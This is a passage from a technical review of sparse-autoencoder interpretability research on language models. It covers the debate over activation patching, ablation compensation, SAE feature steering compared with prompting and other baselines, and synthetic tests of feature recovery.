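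Their toy network takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which always equals x. The first coordinate tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now take the activation (5, 0, 5) from a run with x = 5 and patch parts of it into a run with x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1):

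| What the patch copies | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second coordinates, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Only the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Only the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which weights the first two coordinates equally, works as well as patching the coordinate that carries the signal. The two runs differ by 2.83 along this direction only because their first coordinates differ. But adding 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises both coordinates by 2, and the second affects the output. No input makes the second coordinate 2, so the network never changes its output this way without the patch.

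Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using text like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 signal which name comes first, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use that signal to copy the right name.

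The researchers trained a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched between prompts with the names in opposite order. They trained one in the neurons of layer 8's MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100% no preference remains, and above that the model favours the wrong name.

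| What the patch copies | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, copying one direction had a much larger effect than copying all the neuron values, as in the toy network. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights cancel. Those weights turn 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. In the residual stream, copying the direction doesn't have a larger effect than copying everything, and the effect doesn't depend on a part that later weights cancel.

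The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. If such a direction can be found regardless of what the layer has learned, finding one is only weak evidence of what the layer does.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. Several of them had developed the training method that Makelov et al. criticised.

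Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that can't reach the output and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues first apply this test to the toy network's third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), which is the route the network really uses. The part of this direction that can reach the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along that part keeps only 20% of the effect, for an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

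However, (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45, and the patching formula requires length 1. After rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also keeps its full effect, so the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the suspect one in this network.

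Their broader point doesn't depend on that calculation. In the toy network, ordinary activations vary along (1, 0, 1), and the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. Real representations will often include a part that doesn't affect later layers, so having such a part isn't in itself evidence against a direction. The evidence against the MLP direction is that the effect mostly disappears when that part is removed.

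They also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to need explaining, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In their own experiment, the rate was about 4%, compared with 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that the effect is large for one component. The model's initial odds are about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and the patch removes 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, which leaves roughly 6 to 1, so three such components together would reverse the answer.

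A second experiment, on factual recall, is easier to criticise because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

Researchers still disagree about how to describe a direction like this. In the toy network, patching along the sum of the first two coordinates raises the output by 4, and patching along their difference lowers it by 4. We can say that these coordinates carry two signals that cancel, or that they carry no signal to the output, and both descriptions fit every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second description for GPT-2. They expect most MLPs that lie between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and find it implausible that all of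 these MLPs hold signals that cancel exactly. They also admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about the network, and think the network may have several correct descriptions.

Neither group thinks that GPT-2 normally passes information about the order of the names through this MLP, even though patching one direction in it substantially changes the model's preference. This point of agreement matters most for someone making a claim about a feature.

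SAE features are probably less prone to this problem, because SAE training rewards reconstruction, not the effect of an edit. In the toy network, the dormant coordinate is always 0, so including it in a decoder direction would not improve reconstruction. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect may pick a feature whose decoder direction happens to include a dormant part. Strong steering adds to the risk by amplifying that part's effect.

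### When ablation misses a feature the model uses

A model can use a feature even if ablating it has little or no effect. Suppose a main route adds 3 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a backup route adds nothing while the main one works but adds 2.8 when it fails. Ablating the main route then lowers the preference by only 0.2.

| Edit | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
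| None | 3.0 |
| Ablate the main route | 2.8 |
| Ablate the backup | 3.0 |
| Ablate both | 0 |
| Ablate the main route and hold the backup at its unedited value | 0 |

Ablating the main route causes a drop of only 0.2, although that route produced the whole effect in the unedited run. Such compensation does happen in language models. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found normally dormant components becoming active after an ablation. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 for copying the name.

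Several routes through the model can also contribute to the same answer even before the edit. When Wu and colleagues patched the combined attention output of layer 8 in GPT-2, about 48% of answers switched to the other name. Patching any single head switched none, and patching the two most important heads together switched fewer than 20%. When a researcher patches one head, the others still carry information about the original order. This measure counts only answers that switch, so a single head may have had an effect too small to switch any.

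After an SAE feature is ablated, another feature may still carry the same concept. Training can split one concept among several features, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that ablating one of them may then underestimate how much the concept matters. The reconstruction error may also carry part of the concept, because an edit that preserves this error leaves in place anything about the concept that the SAE failed to capture.

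Researchers can test for compensation in two ways. They can ablate the suspected routes together, using controls of the same total size, or they can ablate the feature while holding later components at their values from the unedited run, which prevents those components from compensating. Both methods require knowing where the backup might be, and both can put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Without such a test, a null result supports at most the claim "Ablating this feature alone had no detectable effect."

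### An audit of features that predict wrong answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAE features that predict a model's mistakes also help cause them. The paper has the same four authors as the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

They used Gemma 3 1B and 4B, two small models from Google, with public SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features at two layers of each model. The questions came from eight multiple-choice datasets on topics such as common sense, science, medicine and fact-checking. They produced nearly 1.5 million prompts by varying the prompt format, the order of the options and whether the model explained its answer. They mainly measured the margin, the model's raw score (logit) for the correct letter minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong letter.

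The features did contain information about errors. Given one wrong answer and one correct answer, a classifier using features from the last token of the prompt could tell which was which 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

A feature could predict errors only because it responds to something about the format, such as the position of the correct option. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each feature's activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the options, and the topic or wording of the question. They converted each measurement to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and rejected any feature that was above the 80th percentile on any of them.

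After this and several other filters, 2,205 of 81,304 candidates remained. The researchers took the best 300 and kept 55 whose decoder directions had a strong direct effect on the scores of the answer letters. They also selected 22 features from the text of the correct option or the strongest wrong one, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

They then edited one feature at a time on test prompts where it was highly active, keeping the reconstruction error. The edits set the feature to zero or its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. As controls, they made the same edits to random features that were active in the same setting. These are the results for the 55 features, with margin shifts averaged regardless of direction:

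| Tokens edited | Margin shift, selected | Margin shift, random | Answers corrected, selected | Answers corrected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 16 of 21,110 edits | 1 of 15,150 edits |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 19 of 20,170 edits | 7 of 13,395 edits |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | 2 of 2,500 edits | 18 of 9,950 edits |

For the question and the options combined, the average shift was 0.187 for the selected features and 0.146 for the random ones, a difference of 0.041 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.067). A shift of 0.187 is small and would turn an even choice between two answers into about 55 to 45. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the edit and other differences between the groups, the difference fell to 0.021 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.048). It remained clear only for the answer options. At the last token, the selected features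 had less effect than the random ones.

Edits to the selected features in the question or options corrected only 0.189% of the answers that had been wrong, compared with 0.058% for the random features. The interval for this difference excludes zero, but these percentages are based on counting the five edits to each feature and prompt separately. Counting each combination of feature and prompt once gives 14 corrections among roughly 3,700 wrong answers for the selected features and 8 among roughly 2,800 for the random ones, or about 0.38% and 0.29%. The selected features' larger count therefore comes mostly from answers that changed under several of the five edits. When each edit is counted separately, edits to the selected features corrected 35 answers and turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones.

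The edits also raised the margin in some cases and lowered it in others, so the average signed shift was only +0.002 for the question and −0.005 for the options. When the researchers changed the prompt format or reordered the options, the selected features were not detectably more consistent than the random ones. Editing the 22 features chosen with knowledge of the answer corrected 6 answers and made 14 correct answers wrong, but this test had no random controls.

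Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method that uses SAE features to detect false statements by a model. Editing its features at the last token shifted the margin by 1.76 on average, over seven times as much as editing random features. But only 5 of the 3,650 edits corrected an answer, which was not detectably better than the other methods. The HalluSAE classifier relied on 711 features, and 679 of them (95.5%) failed the screen for format and topic in every setting where it used them.

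That percentage is hard to interpret because the screen ranks features against each other. If the four percentiles were independent, 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of all features would fail in any one setting, however weakly they depended on format. A feature for chemistry could also fail because it depends on the topic, even if the model does make more mistakes in chemistry. The HalluSAE features were also active far more often than the selected ones, with a median frequency of 58% compared with 0.13%. Nearly all of the HalluSAE features ranked high on at least one kind of dependence, but this doesn't show that they respond only to artefacts. Passing the screen doesn't guarantee that a feature is sound either, since the researchers attached an artefact or semantic warning to 26 of their own 55 features.

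The audit gives some evidence that editing the selected features has a small effect on the model's preferences, but no evidence that these features cause its errors. It also can't rule out a cause spread over many features, because the researchers edited one feature at a time and the others could have compensated.

### Evidence about the model's normal route

One improvement is to set a feature to a value that it has on another real input. This rules out effects that appear only at extreme strengths, but the new value may be incompatible with the rest of the activation. In the toy network, the patch along the sum uses a value from a real run, but no input produces the resulting activation, (3, 2, 1). Even the patch to the genuine coordinate gives an activation that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), because the first and third coordinates are always equal in unedited runs.

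Two checks can reveal such a mismatch. One is to copy the layer's whole activation and see whether the effect remains, which it did not for the GPT-2 MLP. The other is to compare the layer's output before and after the edit. The MLP's output hardly distinguished the two name orders in ordinary runs, but after the patch it distinguished them strongly, in the reverse direction.

A claim about a pathway should also specify what activates the feature and which later component responds to it. Each link then suggests a test:

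1. Ablate the earlier component and check that the feature's activation falls.
2. Edit the feature and check that the later component changes as predicted.
3. Repeat the edit while holding the later component at its unedited value, and check that the effect on the output disappears.

If part of the effect remains in the third test, that part must reach the output by another route. These tests assume that the researcher has identified the right components and that no backup component interferes.

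Makelov and colleagues collected similar evidence for their residual-stream direction. This direction receives output from the heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the order of the names. When projected onto the directions that three name-copying heads can detect, it keeps 91% of its length, compared with about half for a random direction. Their direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. These results connect the direction to components at both ends of the proposed route, which a successful patch alone can't do.

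Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which extend this approach to many features at once. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the nodes of such a circuit are SAE features and reconstruction errors, and researchers test how these nodes affect a task. Including the errors lets researchers see how much of the computation the features leave out. For example, if the features account for 40% of an effect and the error nodes for 50%, most of the explanation is still missing, and a diagram of only the features would not show this.

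Describing the computation with a circuit of this kind assumes that SAE features are suitable units for it. The connections between features also need separate tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat calculated estimates of these connections as a way to choose candidates for intervention, and note that finding features active together doesn't establish a directed circuit.

The model's weights provide another kind of evidence. They show what a feature can affect, and examining them requires no edit to the model. The GPT-2 researchers used the weights to prove that most dimensions of the MLP's neuron activity have no effect on later layers. However, weights don't show which routes the model uses on real inputs. In the toy network, the largest output weight, 2, belongs to the coordinate that is always 0. Multiplying each weight by how much its coordinate changes between the two runs gives 0 × 4,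 2 × 0 and 1 × 4. Only the third product is nonzero, which correctly identifies the third coordinate as the only one that contributes to the change in output.

Direct logit attribution similarly multiplies a feature's activation by the effect that its decoder direction would have on the answer scores if no later layer changed it. The assumption about later layers is strong. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used this calculation to choose their 55 features, but at the last token those features moved the margin less than random ones.

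The residual-stream results in GPT-2 would support the claim "Patching this direction switched the answer in 75% of test cases. The heads that signal the order of the names write to it, and the heads that use that order respond to it." This describes one route the model uses for this task, and others may carry the same signal. For the multiple-choice features, the evidence supports only "Editing these features one at a time slightly changed the model's preferences, and the direction of the change varied between prompts."

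## Comparing feature steering with prompting and other simpler methods

Someone who only wants to control a model's output may not care how the model computes it, but they need to know whether steering a feature works better than the alternatives. Suppose amplifying a "baseball" feature raises the share of answers that mention baseball from 2% to 60%, and matched random edits have no effect. This shows that the feature steers the model. But if adding "mention baseball" to the prompt raises the share to 95%, we can't conclude that SAE features are a good way to steer it.

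Showing that SAE features are a good way to steer requires a fair comparison with other methods. Each method should get the same concepts, the same labelled examples, the same number of tuning attempts, and its own choice of layer. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### The AxBench result

The best-known comparison comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They used Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, and took 500 concepts for each layer from existing descriptions of SAE features. Every concept therefore came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. They compared several methods:

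- **Prompting:** a language model writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.
- **Fine-tuning:** LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.
- **Difference in means:** the average activation on texts without the concept, subtracted from the average on texts with it, gives a steering direction.
- **SAE:** the steering direction is that of the feature whose description supplied the concept. In a second version, labelled examples decide which feature to use.

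A language model gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Otherwise, it can only be 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8% and 17% of answers scored above zero.

| Method | Labelled examples per concept | Average score | Answers above zero |
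|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT | 144 | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE, feature from the description | None | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 144 | 0.157 | 8–16% |

The SAE scored slightly below difference in means, possibly because it didn't use the 144 examples that difference in means did, although using them to choose a feature didn't help. A lack of examples can't explain why the SAE scored far below prompting, which didn't need any either. The researchers caution that the quality of the feature descriptions may have lowered the SAEs' scores. If a description is wrong, the SAE steers towards something else and scores zero, while the other methods work from the stated concept.

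### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that *AxBench* steered with many unsuitable features. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect something in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain words. One feature in Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary", but steering it strongly makes the model repeat "school". Another promotes "hair", and steering it at the right strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

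To find output features, they multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then amplify the feature while running the model on the prompt "In my experience,". The output score is the probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, reduced slightly if its rank is low. Computing the score takes one model run per feature and no labelled examples.

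They reran the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B, with and without dropping features that had low output scores. The scores for the other methods are the ones that *AxBench* reported:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
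| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained on labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it appeared when they reran the method without filtering. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Either could also have changed the scores of the other methods, which they did not rerun.

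Filtering also removes concepts from the test. Suppose another method scores 0.60 on the easier half of the concepts and 0.20 on the harder half, for an average of 0.40. An SAE that scores 0.47 and 0.10 is worse on both halves. But if the filter keeps only the easier half for the SAE, its 0.47 looks better than the other method's 0.40 average over all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on only the concepts that remain after filtering.

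The output score seems to help in choosing between features. But it can't help when a concept has no good feature, and even the filtered SAEs scored only about half as high as prompting.

### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If a good description made a feature easier to steer with, researchers could choose SAEs by their description scores. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models, and compared each SAE's average description score with its average steering score on 100 features (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026).

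Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between the two scores, was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). It is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.298 means that the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity may explain part of the correlation between how well an SAE's features are described and how well they steer. The correlation was 0.543 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, but −0.219 among those with about 520. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.165, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.359. The steering test also uses each feature's own description as the target, so a more accurate description could raise the steering score even if the feature's effect were no stronger. Because the study compares averages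 for whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the better-described features within one SAE steer better.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing features by how much amplifying them changes the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. Like the output score, this method needs no labelled examples. On average, it gave steering scores 52.52% higher than selection by output score. Among the features it selected, the correlation between description scores and steering scores was about zero. That could mean descriptions don't matter for the strongest features, but selecting for strong effects may also leave less variation in steering scores to predict from the descriptions.

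### Predicting how strongly to steer

After choosing a feature, researchers usually find a suitable steering strength by trial and error. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this strength from the SAE's weights in *Look Before You Steer*. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they measured the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

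Features whose decoder directions have many close neighbours needed less steering strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, and there was no correlation at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B.

Khan and colleagues explain this by arguing that pushing the activation by α along one direction also pushes it by αc along a neighbour with cosine similarity c. If the neighbour also promotes refusal, a smaller push is enough. They leave side effects to later work, but their explanation suggests that the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least specific.

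The prediction also saves little effort so far. At layer 20 of the 2B model, 88 of 100 features reached the target, 87 of them at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Trying those three values would be almost as quick as predicting the strength from the geometry.

### Choosing features with labelled text

Labels can help more than they did in *AxBench* if the researcher can also choose the concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature-tag pair, they tested how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag. Their score combines precision and sensitivity, adjusted to make scores comparable between rare and common tags. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with very low output scores, and steered with the 50 best remaining pairs.

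On Gemma 2 9B, the pairs from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the SAE features nearly matched its score for including the concept. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, so choosing features by what activates them was enough to find ones that steer. Arad and colleagues had concluded that activations are a poor guide to which features steer, but they compared the tokens that most activate a feature with the tokens it promotes. They did not use the feature's activity over whole posts on a topic.

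The result shows that some concepts have a feature that steers well. It is weaker evidence that a concept chosen in advance will have one, because the method searches all the tags and features for the best matches. This may be why labels didn't help the SAEs in *AxBench*, where the researchers had to find a feature for each given concept.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven:

- **Concepts.** Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on their new tags but took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used other concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might have improved as well.
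- **Layers.** They steered at layers 17 and 32, while the LoRA scores come from layers 20 and 31.
- **Tuning.** They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each feature, or 400 answers, and used 15 of the instructions at a time to choose the strength. The earlier benchmark used five. They say that it applied one strength to all features, but Wang and colleagues describe it as choosing a strength for each concept.

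One objection to comparing feature steering with prompting is that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train the model to follow instructions. This matters for judging how well SAE directions represent concepts, but not for choosing the most effective tool.

The most useful missing baseline is a difference-in-means direction for each tag, since the same posts would have supplied the data. Without that comparison, the paper's claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" depends on scores from another experiment.

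### Giving the rivals the same data

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, did give the simpler methods the same data. From contrasting examples of wanted and unwanted output, they built a difference-in-means direction, a probe direction, and sets of SAE features chosen by four existing rules. These are the success rates, in percent:

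| Model and task | Difference in means | Probe | SAE sets, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |

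The SAE sets did better than difference in means on Llama, sometimes by a wide margin. On Gemma, they were slightly worse at knowledge conflicts and slightly to moderately better at the other tasks. Liu and colleagues improved most of these results a little by adding features with similar decoder directions.

This is better evidence for SAEs than a comparison with scores taken from other studies, but the researchers tested sets of 100 to 1,500 features, so a good result doesn't show that one named feature steers well. Reporting four SAE rules also gives the SAEs four chances to beat each competing method. The study has no prompting baseline.

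### A comparison that changes several things at once

Even with identical data, a comparison can mix the effect of using an SAE with the effects of other differences. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines how often the answers were in the target language with how relevant they were. A difference-in-means direction scored 84.5, the same method applied to SAE feature activations scored 42.3, and the two prompts tested scored 67.7 and 67.3.

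Both difference-in-means versions used 10 million tokens per language, so the SAE version did not lack data. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the reported settings apply steering at layer 20 without the SAE and at layer 25 with it. SAEs were available for only some layers, so the version without the SAE also had more layers to choose from.

The two directions would be closely related if the layer were the same. Averaging h = b + Dz + e over each language and subtracting gives

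D(z̄₁ − z̄₂) = (h̄₁ − h̄₂) − (ē₁ − ē₂),

where the bars mark averages and the subscripts mark the target and source languages. The SAE direction is therefore the plain direction minus the difference in average reconstruction error. If the SAE reconstructs both languages well, the two are almost the same.

The two edits can still differ in length. Both methods used a strength of 5, which makes the plain edit exactly 5 long. The SAE version scales the list of changes in feature activations to length 5 before the decoder turns it into a direction. For example, if it changes two features by equal amounts, and their decoder directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the edit is 6.1 long when both features go up and 3.5 long when one goes up and the other goes down.

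The 42.2-point gap could therefore come from the layer, the size of the edit, poor reconstruction of some languages, or a combination of these. If both methods steered at layer 25 with edits of equal size, only poor reconstruction would be left to explain any remaining gap.

The prompting baseline may also be weak. It scored only 7.1 when the target language was English, which is surprisingly low for a model that follows English instructions. Still, the plain direction did better than prompting here and much worse than prompting in *AxBench*, so the best simple method depends on the task.

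### Which comparative claims hold up

| Claim | How researchers chose the features | Labelled data | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting steers towards a described concept better than an SAE feature | Description, output score or tagged posts | None for prompting; none to at least 50 tagged posts per concept for the SAE | Good, for Gemma 2 |
| Choosing features by their effect improves SAE steering | Output score or change in token probabilities | None | Good, but the size of the gain is uncertain |
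| A single SAE feature steers as well as LoRA | Match with tagged posts | At least 50 tagged posts per concept for the SAE; 144 examples for LoRA | Weak, because the concepts and layers differed |
| Sets of SAE features steer better than a difference-in-means direction | Four statistical rules | The same contrasting examples for both | Good on Llama 2 7B, mixed on Gemma 2 2B |
| SAE features are worse than plain directions for controlling language | Average difference between languages | 10 million tokens per language for both | Weak, because the layers differed |
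| More interpretable SAEs steer better | One random sample of features per SAE | None | A weak association that sparsity may partly explain |

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle more of this by combining several SAEs with the same selection rules and comparing them with plain directions given equal labels and tuning. For a known target, they recommend trying a plain direction before training an SAE and searching its features. An SAE makes more sense when researchers will reuse its features for many questions, or when they don't yet know which concepts to look for and so have nothing to label.

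## Testing whether the autoencoder found the model's underlying features

A feature can be easy to describe and good for steering without matching any variable the model represents. To test for a match, researchers need to know what the model represents, but nobody knows this for a language model. They therefore build synthetic activations from features they choose, train an SAE on those activations, and count how many of the chosen features it finds.

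### Two ways to score recovery

The researcher assigns each underlying feature a direction fᵢ. To make one activation, they pick a few features at random, multiply each one's direction by a strength, and add the results. They give the SAE only these sums as input.

One score compares directions. For each underlying feature, it takes the cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction:

recovery(fᵢ) = max over j of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

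Researchers usually count the feature as recovered if this is above 0.8 or 0.9.

The other score measures whether the SAE feature is active when the underlying feature is present. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS/(P + S). The feature with precision 0.90 and sensitivity 0.45 in the earlier worked example has an F1 of 0.60.

An SAE can score well on directions and badly on activity, or the reverse, because directions depend on the decoder and activity depends on the encoder. SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark Chanin used in his audit, reports both scores. It has 16,384 underlying features in random directions and imitates some of the structure researchers expect in language. A few features are common and most are rare. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and features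 with the same parent are never active together.

The benchmark's direction score, GT-MCC, pairs each SAE feature with a different underlying feature to maximize total similarity, then averages the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. Its activity score, GT-F1, pairs each SAE feature with the underlying feature whose activity correlates best with it, then computes F1.

An SAE can score perfectly on both measures while missing most of the underlying features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, so it can match at most a quarter of the underlying ones. Chanin's artificial SAE, made of the first 4,096 underlying features, scores 1.0 on both measures with 12,288 features missing. It would score about 25% if we measured the share of underlying features recovered instead.

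### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

| | All features equally common | Some features far more common than others |
|---|---|---|
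| Variance explained | About 67% for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | About 71% for all four designs |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by the other three | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) | 7–9% |

In the right-hand column, the most common features are active in 6.3% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explain about the same amount of variance there, but TopK recovers around five times as many features as the others. Variance explained is therefore a poor indicator of recovery.

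An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features because it has many directions to choose from. With 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some combination of 20 will come fairly close to most activations, even if the directions are wrong.

The 7–9% of features that the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most common. With frequencies spread this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An SAE that found exactly those would have found most of what is active on a typical sample, but it would not help someone looking for a rare feature.

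Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that SAEs that reconstruct their inputs better can be worse at recovering the underlying features. He trained a small network to compress 32 input features into eight numbers. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. For each value of k, he trained three TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the eight numbers. He counted a feature as recovered at a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

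| Active features allowed (k) | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Fewer than two input features are active in an average sample, so k = 4 already allows more than the average sample needs. At k = 13, the SAE can combine more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can rebuild almost any activation from directions that don't match the input features. Someone choosing between these SAEs by reconstruction error would pick the worst one for finding features. Setting the right sparsity isn't enough either, since three of the four designs Korznikov and colleagues tested at the right sparsity still failed.

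We can't infer from either setting what share of a real model's features an SAE recovers. The 3,200 features are more crowded than those of the same paper's Gemma SAEs, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions rather than every 14. In other ways the test is easier than with a real model, because the features are independent of each other and the researchers knew how many there were.

### When the data determine the features

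An SAE can miss the underlying features for two reasons. Several sets of features might fit the data equally well, in which case no method could determine which is right. Or only one set might fit, but training didn't find it. In the second case the features are identifiable, usually up to their order and scale.

Suppose we know the directions, and two different codes z and z' with at most k active features produce the same activation. Then

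D(z − z') = 0,

and z − z' has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in it is a combination of the others, then z − z' must be zero and the codes are the same. In 100 dimensions, any 40 random directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so a code with 20 active features is unique. Known results in sparse coding extend this to the directions themselves, given enough varied samples and no noise.

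So the features in this synthetic test are identifiable in principle, and TopK's 99.9% shows that training can find them when they are equally common. The other three designs must have failed because of how they were trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, because the true number of active features varies from sample to sample, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to that.

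The uniqueness proof requires an exact reconstruction, however, and these SAEs left about 30% of the variance unexplained. Guarantees that tolerate some error are much stricter. A standard one, again for known directions, requires

(2k − 1)μ < 1,

where μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions, ignoring sign. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest pair has a similarity of about 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. TopK succeeded with 20. The guarantee is a worst-case one, and failing to meet it doesn't mean that recovery will fail. It does mean that nobody can cite the theory as a reason to trust an SAE trained on a crowded space.

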